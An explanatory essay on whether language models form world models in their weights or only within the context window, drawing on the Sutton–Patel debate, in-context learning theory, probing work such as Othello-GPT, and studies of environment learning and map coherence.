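# Do language models build a world model during use, or only within the context window?

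## The question, and what counts as a world model

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Training sets its weights, which are billions of internal numbers that normally stay fixed after release. Anything the model later takes in about a particular user, office or problem sits in its context window, which is the text it can take into account at once, including instructions, conversation and documents. That material is lost when the session ends unless other software has saved it. A world model, in the loosest sense, is an internal representation of the state or workings of an environment that the system uses to produce its output. Researchers disagree about whether language models have world models at all, whether they can build new ones from the text in the context window, and whether anything they build that way lasts.

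### Sutton and Patel

*Richard Sutton*, the transcript of a September 2025 interview, records an unusually direct disagreement about whether language models build world models. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, hosts a podcast about AI. His guest, Richard Sutton, won the 2024 Turing Award and is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts. Patel began from the common view that a network could hardly imitate trillions of words of internet text without building a model of the world. Sutton disagreed with nearly all of it. He said that the people who wrote the text have a model of the world, but that a network doesn't acquire one by mimicking them. In his view, the network can "predict what a person would say" but can't predict what will happen.

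Patel pointed out that a language model will predict a user's reply if asked. Sutton granted that the model would answer well, but denied that its answer was a prediction in any substantive sense, because nothing changes in the model when the answer turns out wrong. A system that has really predicted something, he argued, can be surprised, and adjusts when it is. Patel thought that language models do adjust, inside the context window. For example, a model working on a mathematics problem will write out one approach, reject it and start again with another. Sutton replied that the next word is the model's own action and has nothing to do with how the world will respond.

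This rests on Sutton's view that a belief about the world is something its holder can check against what happens next, during ordinary life and without a teacher. Systems that predict their surroundings or collect rewards can make that check, but a language model in conversation produces a sentence and never finds out whether it was the right one. Sutton therefore also rejected Patel's compromise, that imitation gives a model a good starting point (a "prior") from which it can later learn by experience. He argued that a prior is a first guess at the truth, so a model without a standard of truth cannot have a prior.

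About a week later, Patel (2025) restated Sutton's position in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* and agreed with parts of it. He accepted as a real weakness that language models learn nothing while running for users, which is where most of their computing is spent. He also conceded that they need an enormous number of examples, depend on a finite stock of human data, and lack continual learning, the ability to gain competence from a stream of new experience without losing what they learned before. But he would not deny a representation the name "world model" because of its origin. He objected that doing so defines the term by the process someone thinks necessary to build a world model and ignores what the representation can do.

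Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the same argument with a concrete example. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the network represents features of the task as helical curves in a six-dimensional space and rotates them. This mechanism could not be inferred from the phrase "predicts the next token". The objection is sound, because the goal of training does not determine what mechanisms form inside the model. But it doesn't answer Sutton's complaint about surprise, which concerns what happens after training ends.

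Sutton has pressed that complaint further in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reported that he left John Carmack's company Keen in July to build an AI that learns in real time. He co-founded the new firm, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, a host suggested that today's assistants do learn, since they keep memories about their users and pick things up in context. "Their weights never change," Sutton replied. Javed answered more carefully. He said that giving a model more context changes its state, and that the model has already learned in training to use a changed state for its next prediction, but he does not call this learning. So Javed accepts the mechanism that Patel had pointed to, and the remaining dispute is about how much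 that mechanism can do.

Sutton's criticism is aimed at systems that only imitate and that stop learning once they are released. He exempts some systems that contain language models. In a 2026 speech, summarised in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he credited the programming agent Claude Code and the mathematics system AlphaProof with true discovery, because code can be tested and formal proofs can be checked. In a July interview by 金 (2026), *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, he regretted the field's years of reliance on human data and saw the arrival of agents as a way back to learning from experience.

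### What changes when a model reads, and what stays fixed

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

p(next token | text so far; θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights. To write a reply, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

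In pre-training, developers run the network over a vast collection of text and compare its probabilities with the token that actually came next. The surprise is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to that token. It is near zero when p is near one and large when p is small. Gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the surprise. Developers next train the network on examples of good answers and on tasks with rewards. Further training of an already trained model on new material is called fine-tuning. During deployment, when people use the model, the weights θ no longer change. The model therefore has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Later news reaches the weights only when the developer trains and releases another model, and this delay is called the retraining lag.

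While the network processes a text, it also produces many intermediate numbers, called activations or hidden states. These depend on the input and are used only for that input, whereas the weights are the same for every prompt. In-context learning is a change in behaviour that material in the context window causes without changing the weights. For example, a model has learned in context if a prompt defines several invented words and the model then uses them correctly. In the formula, only the text to the left of the semicolon has changed.

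This helps show where Sutton and Patel talked past each other. Patel asked whether next-token prediction isn't exactly predicting and then updating on the surprise. It is during training, when surprise changes θ. In deployment, an unexpected word from a user or a program the model has called changes only the text so far, and through it the next prediction. Sutton is therefore right about the weights, because they are fixed in deployment by design. But a constant θ does not show that the model can't learn anything new. The formula for fitting a straight line to a set of points is also constant, yet it returns different lines for different sets of points. Experiments are needed to determine whether pre-training has put a comparable procedure into the weights, one that takes in a description of an unfamiliar situation and returns a model of it.

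### Four places where a change could end up

Suppose a firm has an assistant that runs on a language model. Expense claims above £500 used to go to the head of department for approval, but on Tuesday the firm changed the procedure, and they now go to the finance desk. On Friday an employee asks the assistant how to get reimbursed for a £700 train ticket.

The assistant may not have access to any record of the change. In that case, it will describe the old procedure if that is in its instructions, or else whatever firms usually do. A newer model would not help, since the firm's internal memo is unlikely to be in its training data. In his conversation with Patel, Sutton calls the general problem the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much larger than any system in it that nobody can put in everything beforehand, least of all the habits of one workplace and its people. Patel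 had already run into this problem in practice. In June 2025, he reported for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that he had spent perhaps a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his production work, and had found it hard to get humanlike labour from them.

The change may be in the context window, because the employee has pasted in the memo or the session contains the week's emails. The assistant can then reach the right answer in two ways. It might merely repeat the phrase "finance desk" from the memo. A network can do that with very simple machinery, such as an induction circuit, which continues A with B because B followed A earlier in the text. Or it might have worked out how approval now runs in this firm. A question about something the memo doesn't mention can help distinguish the two. For example, will the refund be late if the head of department is on holiday until the end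 of the month? It would have been late under the old procedure, but should not be under the new one. A model that answers enough varied questions of this kind correctly has some claim to an in-context world model, meaning one that it has inferred from the context window and can use for tasks other than continuing the same text.

Another possibility is external memory. The assistant, or the software around it, writes a note to a file on Tuesday, and the software loads the note into a fresh session on Friday. The note lasts between sessions, but it is only text, so the network has to read it again each time and rebuild whatever it builds from it. If Tuesday's note leaves out that a rule applies only above £500, Friday's understanding will lack that limit too. The "memories" that Sutton's host had in mind work this way.

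Finally, the change may be in the weights, so that the assistant gives the new answer even in an empty session with no notes. A few commercial systems already do something like this. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed named two models of the code editor Cursor, whose makers collect data from many users and update the shared weights in batches. He thinks this is a poor fit for a single customer who wants to teach one copy of the model something specific without contending with a hundred thousand other people. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes a start-up, Engram, that hopes to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that the model has the kind of knowledge of the company that an employee has after several years. Test-time training changes the weights using the input the model is currently processing. All these methods risk damaging old facts when they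 update the weights for a new one, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

We can't tell from a correct answer on Friday alone which of these places it came from. To find out, we have to remove the possible sources one at a time, first closing the session and then deleting the notes, and ask again after each step.

### A definition that experiments can use

Much of the disagreement about world models comes from how loosely the term is used. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, proposed criteria that an experimenter can check. They start with a world W, which can be anything from a living room to a pair of numbers. The network receives only data X, which an observation function α produces from W, as a camera turns a room into an image. The network is a function f from X to an output Y.

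The next step is to cut the network in two. The first part, f₁, turns the input into activations in an internal space Z, and the second part, f₂, turns those activations into the output, so that f = f₂ ∘ f₁ (first apply f₁, then f₂). The candidate world model M is a simplified picture of W. One function, φ₁, leads straight from the world to the picture, as a person might mark a robot's position on a floor plan. Another function, g, reads the picture off the activations. The space Z contains the world model M if the two routes agree:

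φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

Observing the world, running the first part of the network and reading off the result with g gives the same picture as looking at the world directly. Li and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a robot vacuum cleaner and with a network that Alec Radford and co-workers trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The office assistant also fits the scheme.

| | Robot vacuum | Review network | Office assistant |
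|---|---|---|---|
| World W | A real living room | Reviewers and their feelings | The firm and how it handles claims |
| Observation α | A camera | Writing and collecting reviews | People writing emails and memos |
| Input X | Camera images | Review text | Text in the context window |
| Output Y | Motor commands | Next character | Next token |
| Model M | Robot's place on a floor plan | Writer's sentiment | Who approves which claim |

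Both g and φ₁ must be simple. With a complicated enough g, one could extract almost anything from almost any network, because g itself would compute it. Researchers usually choose a linear function for g, called a probe, and train it to read a given property from a model's activations. Where nobody can describe the world mathematically, Li and colleagues accept as φ₁ a function that a person can understand, such as a reader's judgement of whether a review is positive. Real networks are unlikely to satisfy the equality exactly, so a good approximation is enough. A network can therefore have a world model and also rely on brittle shortcuts, as with Othello-GPT, a small network trained on the moves of a board game.

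But a probe may succeed only because the picture M is already easy to read from the input X. Counts of which words occur near each other, for example, roughly encode many facts about the world in linear form, including some geography, so a network that takes in such counts need not have worked anything out. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model *learned* only if no equally simple function could read M directly from X. They call it *emergent* if no simple function can read M from the output Y either. This second condition excludes cases like a sentiment classifier, which has to represent sentiment to do its task.

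Under the "learned" condition, it matters whether the office memo states the new rule. If it states that the finance desk now approves large claims, finding that rule in the activations proves little, because the rule is already in the text. But if the context window holds only a week of emails, in which the head of department sends back three claims and finance pays two, a probe that recovers the rule has found something the network had to compute. A good experiment on in-context world models therefore gives the model evidence of a structure without stating it.

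A further condition is that the network must use the world model. Suppose the space Z has two halves, Z₁ and Z₂, with a perfect world model in Z₁, while the rest of the network, f₂, depends only on Z₂. The probe would succeed, but the model would have no effect on the output. Such information is an inert representation. To rule it out, researchers perform a causal intervention, changing or removing part of the activations and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Radford and co-workers found a single neuron that tracked the sentiment of a review. When they held it at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive text. The neuron determined only the tone, not the next character, so Li and colleagues count it as a *causal* world model but not a complete one. Formally, let h pick out the relevant aspect of the output, here its tone. The model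 M is causal if this aspect varies and some function φ₂ predicts it from M alone, so that h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g.

They also allow for a *local* world model, which holds only for some part W′ of the world, and they suspect that general-purpose systems have local world models at best. Anything a model infers from a context window would be local in this sense, since it concerns one firm, game or invented town.

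The definition concerns what is inside the network, so correct answers alone don't show that it has a world model. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues see no use in saying that the table models the game. Other researchers judge by behaviour, so two experiments on the same network can support opposite conclusions without either being mistaken.

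The definition also covers only states. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions, which Sutton cares about most, to future work. Sutton told Patel that an agent has four parts: a policy that chooses what to do, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component that works out the present situation, and a transition model that predicts what will follow from an action. The M of the definition belongs with perception. In a July 2026 talk, reported by 胡 (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, Sutton reserved the word "model" for the transition model alone. He also objected to treating a world model as a low-level physics simulator. He wanted it to predict, for example, whether taking a certain job would make one happy. An assistant that correctly represents that a claim is now with the finance desk would satisfy Li and colleagues, given the other conditions. Sutton would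 want to know whether it can also predict what happens if the employee withdraws the claim and resubmits it as two claims of £350.

### Three questions in place of one

The question of whether language models build world models during use has no single answer, because a model may succeed at one part of the task and fail at another.

1. *Is there a world model in the weights?* This concerns what pre-training leaves behind, and it is where Sutton's charge of mere mimicry stands or falls. Probes and causal interventions on trained networks bear on it directly. A yes would still be compatible with a system that never takes in anything new.

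2. *Does one form in context?* Here the model has to meet a situation that its training could not have covered, such as an invented world or last Tuesday's procedure, and do more with it than repeat the wording. Patel's reply to Sutton depends on this. The evidence has to come in two kinds, since a representation may be present in the activations and yet inert when the model needs it for a task.

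3. *Does anything persist?* A model might map an invented town perfectly and have no trace of it an hour later. Notes in a file can carry text across the gap, and changes to the weights might carry more. Patel returned to the point in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), where he observed that AI companies were paying for whole training environments to teach models to use a web browser or to build financial models in Excel. If models will soon learn on the job by themselves, he argued, that effort is pointless.

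## What theory says a model with fixed weights can learn from its context

Theorists have proposed two learning procedures that a model might acquire in pre-training and then use while its weights stay fixed. In one, the model identifies which situation from its training matches the current one. In the other, its layers perform something like gradient descent on the contents of the prompt.

### Choosing among known possibilities

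Most documents stick to a subject. A biography moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a network that predicts biographies well has to notice that it is reading one. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that in-context learning is a by-product of this skill. They use the word "concept" for the hidden property that shapes a whole document. If a prompt pairs Einstein with German and Gandhi with Indian and then names Marie Curie, the model infers the concept and continues with "Polish". In symbols:

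p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

In effect, the model makes a prediction under every concept, weights each prediction by the concept's probability given the prompt, and adds up the results. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to the concept's prior (its probability before the prompt) multiplied by the probability of the prompt under that concept.

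In the firm whose expense procedure changed, let world A be the one where the head of department still approves large claims, and world B the one where the finance desk does. Suppose the assistant starts with a 5% probability for world B, and each email it reads is three times as likely in world B as in world A. It would name the finance desk 90% of the time if it were certain of world B, and 10% of the time if it were certain of world A.

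| Emails read | Odds of B to A | Probability of B | Chance of answering "finance desk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 19 | 5% | 14% |
| 1 | 3 : 19 | 14% | 21% |
| 2 | 9 : 19 | 32% | 36% |
| 3 | 27 : 19 | 59% | 57% |
| 4 | 81 : 19 | 81% | 75% |
| 5 | 243 : 19 | 93% | 84% |

The weights are the same in every row. A low prior only slows learning. Even if world B had started at one in a million, thirteen emails would make it the more probable world. But a prior of zero stays at zero however many times we multiply it by three. On this account, context can make any world probable to the model if training gave that world a prior above zero, but not otherwise.

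Xie and colleagues proved, under strong assumptions, that the model's predictions approach the best possible ones as the number of examples in the prompt grows. They assumed that the training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each. The network must have learned the distribution of this text exactly, and the prompt's concept must be one of those that generated the text. Each example must also add more information about the concept than is lost through the unnatural transitions between examples.

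They then trained small networks on an artificial language with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of examples in the prompt, but not when the training text had only one concept. The networks also failed on prompts from five new concepts. The theory doesn't explain some of their results. It considers only the training distribution, but networks of 12 and 16 layers that predicted held-out text equally well scored 81% and 85% on in-context tasks. Accuracy also varied by 10–40% when the same four examples came in a different order, whereas order makes no difference in the office calculation.

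Later work has loosened some of these assumptions. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes an analysis that drops Xie and colleagues' restrictions and finds an upper bound on the error that shrinks in proportion to the length of the context. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) sets out a Bayesian account for large models in practical use. But nobody can list the concepts in a commercial model or look up their priors, so it is hard to say which worlds the account rules out. An invented town may only be a new combination of streets, shops and directions that the model knows well, and Xie and colleagues suggest that a model could handle some unseen concepts by recombining familiar parts. If the account is right, there is a limit to what a model can learn from its context, but it could apply only to worlds very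 different from what the model already knows.

### Attention as a step of gradient descent

The rival account is based on the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. A transformer's attention layers compare each token with the others and pass information between them according to how well they match. This computation is close to what gradient descent does on a simple problem.

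Suppose a prompt contains two points, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and asks for the y that goes with x = 3. To fit a line y = wx, we can start from w = 0 and take one step of gradient descent on the squared error:

Δw = −(η/N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ

N is the number of points and η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.4, which makes the numbers come out exactly, the step is 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2. The line is now y = 2x, and the prediction for x = 3 is 6. We can get the same prediction without working out w by multiplying each xᵢ by the new x, using the result as a weight on yᵢ, and adding up: 0.2 × (2×(1×3) + 4×(2×3)) = 6. This is an attention calculation, because it adds up the old y values, each weighted by how well its point matches the new one.

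von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that a single attention layer of a simplified kind can carry out such a step exactly. They also trained networks on random problems of this type, typically with ten points each, and the training arrived at weights that matched their construction. Networks with several layers behaved like several steps of gradient descent, with a refinement that made them better than the plain method. Akyürek and colleagues had worked in parallel on a more elaborate construction that needs a chain of layers for one step. As von Oswald and colleagues point out, it isn't clear that training ever finds those weights.

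This is good evidence that training can put a learning procedure into fixed weights, but much weaker evidence that language models use this one. The proof leaves out softmax, the operation that turns attention scores into proportions in a standard transformer, and packs each x and y into one token, although the later experiments relax this. All the problems tested are regression problems. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* objects that the study mostly concerns one-layer networks on toy problems and leaves models like GPT unexplained.

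A test on a real language model counts against the simplest version of the account, in which reading examples is equivalent to fine-tuning on them. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) gave LLaMa-7B eight examples from a news classification task, either in the prompt or as training data for three variants of gradient descent. Changing the order of the examples affected the model far more when they were in the prompt. A network could still be running gradient descent on a smaller model inside its activations, which this comparison wouldn't detect.

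### Context as a temporary change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found an equivalence that holds for attention of any kind. In each block of a transformer, an attention layer feeds a small ordinary network, which begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention layer's output when the model sees only the current token, and a′ its output when the model sees the context as well. The block without the context gives exactly the same result as the block with it if we add to W

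ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

With single numbers in place of vectors, let W = 4, and let attention output a = 2 without the context and a′ = 3 with it. With the context, the product is 4 × 3 = 12. Without it, the formula gives ΔW = 4 × 1 × 2 / 4 = 2, and the adjusted weight gives the same product, (4 + 2) × 2 = 12. In a real network, ΔW is a matrix of rank one, which means it is the product of one column of numbers and one row. Standard transformer blocks also need an adjustment to another set of weights, the biases. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends an earlier version of the result to every token position and to the layer arrangement that working models use.

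This somewhat weakens Sutton's remark that an assistant's weights never change. For any one prediction, some altered set of weights would have produced it with no context. But the hardware never computes those weights. Each token also has its own weight change, ΔW, so in general no single change can exactly replace the whole context. Dherin and colleagues looked for an approximate one, which they call a "thought patch". In a one-layer network trained on regression, a patch fitted to enough sample questions also worked well on questions outside the sample.

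The equivalence is algebraic and holds exactly for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. It therefore shows that whatever a model took from its context could have come from different weights, but not that the model learned anything useful. The evidence for useful learning comes from a separate comparison, in which the implied weight changes in a trained network pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning on the same examples. That experiment also used linear regression, and Innocenti and Achour leave models trained on language to future work.

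### Recognising a world and learning one

Neither account yet explains when a network will learn a new world instead of matching it to an old one. Wang, Chen and colleagues studied this directly in *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025), which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. Their networks predict what an agent will observe after each action. They aren't language models, but they also read a long sequence with fixed weights.

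In what the study calls environment recognition, the network has stored a model of each training environment e in its weights, and it uses the context C only to tell which one it is in. With q for the current situation and action:

p(next observation | q, C) = Σₑ p(e | q, C) · pₑ(next observation | q)

This is the Bayesian formula of Xie and colleagues with environments in place of concepts. In environment learning, the network skips the identification and goes by what has followed q in the context so far:

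p(next observation | q, C) = p(q, next observation | C) / p(q | C)

In the simplest case, learning from context is counting. If an agent has turned left at a junction ten times and met a wall nine times, the network assigns a 90% probability to a wall.

Wang and colleagues derived upper bounds on the error of each method in an environment outside the training set. They measure error as the largest difference between the predicted and true probabilities of any event. For recognition, part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the length of the context. But a remainder persists however long the context grows, and it equals the mismatch between the new environment and the closest one the network knows. The bound for learning has no such remainder:

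error ≤ √(2·|O|·|S|·|A|·log(4|O|/δ)) / √T

Here |O|, |S| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations, states and actions, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ once T is large enough. Learning a more complex world requires a longer context. For a world with ten fully visible states and four actions, the formula guarantees an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence only after about 535,000 steps. This is a worst-case figure, and actual networks can do far better. The derivation also assumes that the context covers all states and actions evenly, but a context such as a week of office emails does not.

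They compared the bounds and predicted that training on many fairly simple environments would favour learning over recognition, and that both need varied environments and long contexts. They also expected long training on a few environments to move a network back towards recognition, because its stored models would become so good.

They first tested this on the task of balancing a pole on a cart, varying gravity, the pole's length, and the masses of the cart and pole. A network trained on four versions of the task did much better on those four than on new ones. An earlier checkpoint of this network did worse on those four but better on new ones, as the last prediction implies. A network trained on 8,000 versions handled new ones, but it needed more than ten steps of context to overtake the four-version network.

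The larger experiment used computer-generated mazes. The four training sets each had 320 million images but differed in the number of mazes and in the length of each run, which was either 10,000 or 100 steps. The scores below measure, in decibels, how closely the predicted next image matched the real one. An increase of three decibels means the squared error is roughly halved.

| Training set | Familiar mazes, after 10,000 steps | New mazes, after 1 step | New mazes, after 10,000 steps |
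|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 mazes, long runs | 25.05 | 16.37 | 24.65 |
| 128 mazes, long runs | 26.00 | 17.54 | 21.52 |
| 32,000 mazes, short runs | 20.48 | 18.45 | 20.31 |
| 128 mazes, short runs | 21.77 | 18.01 | 19.63 |

With long runs, the network trained on 128 mazes did slightly better than the one trained on 32,000 in familiar mazes, but about three decibels worse in new ones. Once the network trained on 32,000 mazes had seen enough of a new maze, it did almost as well there as in a familiar one. With short runs, even training on 32,000 mazes did not produce this result. When Wang and colleagues shuffled 20% or 50% of the observations in the context, performance fell more for the network trained on more mazes, which suggests that it relied more on the context and less on its weights.

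These results help explain the failure in Xie and colleagues' artificial language. Its five concepts were few enough to store separately, so recognizing them was enough to do well in training. But the "new" mazes came from the same generator as the training mazes, so a Bayesian could describe the network's learned ability to map mazes as a prior that covers mazes in general. Pre-training text is extremely varied, so language models may well meet the diversity condition, at least for kinds of situations that people often write about. The length condition is more worrying for long sessions. When the team trained a network on 40,000 runs through simulated homes, each 2,000 steps long, its score on new homes fell from 24.92 after 1,000 steps to 22.98 after 10,000.

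### Byrnes's argument against learning by imitation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that no amount of context can replace weight updates. His standard for continual learning is a system like AlphaZero, a game-playing program that starts from random weights and becomes an expert by playing against itself. It improves by updating its weights, and later improvements build on earlier ones.

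Byrnes asks us to imagine a reinforcement learner that gets better at the Atari game Breakout over a million steps, while a transformer trains to predict this teacher's moves. We then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes thinks it would not keep improving for another ten million moves, until it played in ways its teacher never had. He grants that a perfect imitator would. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable process and could never run on a real computer, would eventually find the teacher's own learning algorithm. But a transformer can only learn the closest match among the computations it is able to perform. To keep improving, it would have to reproduce, in temporary activations, what its teacher achieved by changing its weights millions of times. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what millions of learning steps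 produce is to run them, and that a system which does so is no longer imitating.

He accepts that a transformer can imitate a few weight updates, citing von Oswald and colleagues. To show the limit he sees, he proposes training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that it would fail on hard questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. The network has only a fixed number of layers in which to build each idea on the previous one, and it starts afresh with each token.

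The main objection is that a model's first layers can read text that its last layers produced, so the number of serial steps grows with every token. One critic added that the activations a model keeps from earlier tokens serve much the same purpose as updated weights. A model might explain matrices to itself in a form that suits it, then use that explanation when it gets to eigenvectors. Byrnes replied that such notes are just like extra textbook pages, which the model has to make sense of with the same weights as before. He said that if a student sent her notes back in time, her younger self would still need weeks of study. The critic conceded that current models are bad at this kind of learning, but thought that reinforcement learning could train them to write notes that work.

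Others attributed the problem to the transformer rather than to imitation. If each layer performs at most a fixed number of gradient steps, a network of limited depth can't run a long learning process in a single pass, however it is trained. A network with a large internal state that carries over from step to step might be able to. Byrnes agrees that this is possible in principle but doubts that training would find the right weights. In *Automating Continual Learning*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) trained self-referential networks, which modify their own parameters as they run, to find a procedure for learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. Their success is some evidence against Byrnes's doubt, but their training objective directly rewarded learning without forgetting, so it doesn't show that imitation would produce such a procedure.

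One claimed counterexample is *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, a DeepMind study of transformers that trained on the histories of reinforcement learners and then improved at tasks with their weights fixed. A reader commenting on *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* pointed out that the tasks were narrow and that such a system can learn only from the few episodes that fit in its context window. Byrnes objects that these experiments don't show whether the transformers learned a skill from the reinforcement learners or learned how to learn. He suggests cutting off the training histories before the reinforcement learners reach their best performance. If the transformers have acquired the reinforcement learners' way of learning, they should go on to beat anything they were shown.

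Another critic said that ten years ago the same reasoning would have seemed to rule out models doing software tasks that take a person eight hours, because these involve some learning about unfamiliar code. Byrnes answered that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do such tasks without learning anything new. This reply weakens his position somewhat, because it lets him reclassify almost any success as a recombination of old knowledge. The linear algebra experiment is useful because it fixes beforehand what counts as new, although Byrnes acknowledged that nobody had run it.

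Only one of his premises, that a fixed number of layers limits the serial steps in a single pass, follows from the network's design. The others are empirical. Researchers would have to find out how many serial steps a new set of concepts needs, how much of an idea survives being written down and reread, and whether training ever produces a procedure that keeps working on inputs longer than the training examples. His argument predicts very little about the much smaller worlds that fit in a prompt, such as a firm's new approval rule, because a few layers may be enough for them.

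## Evidence that training puts a model of the world into the weights

A language model has to interpret every new prompt using what training left in its weights. Sutton argues that this is only skill at mimicking people. The first strong evidence that next-token prediction can put a world model in the weights came from research using a board game.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs several squares away, so the current position is hard to work out from a list of moves.

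Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. It had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can move. They gave it no rules and no hint that the tokens formed a grid. They trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. In games that it had not seen, the first copy's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second copy's 5.17%, against 93.29% for a network with random weights. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the team removed every training game that opened with the move C5, a quarter of the game tree.

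The team then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% or so for a network with random weights. A probe with two layers got only 1.7% wrong. That accuracy can't all have come from the probe itself, because the same kind of probe still got about 25% wrong on the random network.

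To find out whether the network used this board, they edited the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed, then let the computation continue. They had to repeat the edit at each later layer, because those layers also used information that the earlier edit hadn't changed. The results showed that the network does use the board to predict moves. Across 1,000 positions, its predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the altered board, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

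The linear probes failed because they were trained to predict each disc's colour. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and co-workers found that the network linearly encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Let m be +1 for the mover's own disc and −1 for an opponent's, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when m × t = 1. A linear probe can add multiples of m and t but can't multiply them, so it could not recover the colour. Nanda and co-workers could also change the network's moves by shifting the activations along the direction for m. The original result is stronger because a linear probe is enough to read the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including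 LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the board's layout.

But training stored a procedure for turning a list of moves into a board, not any particular board. The board itself consists of activations, which are gone when the game ends. Most test positions were probably new to the network, so in a limited sense it does build a model of its situation during use. The rules, however, were the same in every game. In the office example, the board corresponds to the status of each expense claim, and the rules correspond to the approval procedure. Othello-GPT is good evidence that a network can keep track of claims under a fixed procedure, but it is no evidence that a network can learn a new one during use.

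### Taxi routes through an incoherent Manhattan

A high rate of legal moves can also be weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

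They therefore proposed two tests that compare longer continuations. In the compression test, two sequences lead to the same state, and a network with a coherent world model should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the sequences lead to different states, and the network should identify which continuations are valid after one but not the other.

Their main experiment represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, a second from shortest routes on maps with distances randomly altered to simulate varying traffic, and a third from random walks. The team then had the networks plan new trips, while replacing some of their turns with random legal ones to simulate detours.

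| | Shortest routes | Altered distances | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the network | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Training sequences | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Next turn is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression score (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
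| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% replaced | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The first network's training routes were about 40 tokens long. If its test routes were similar in length, replacing 1% of turns would put at least one detour in roughly a third of them, and roughly a third failed. In that case, a single detour was usually enough to make the network fail, although a probe could read the current location from its activations nine times out of ten.

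Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map that the third network's routes implied. The map needed streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips don't explain the network's map. Still, this network handled detours well, so a map can be incoherent in places and remain useful.

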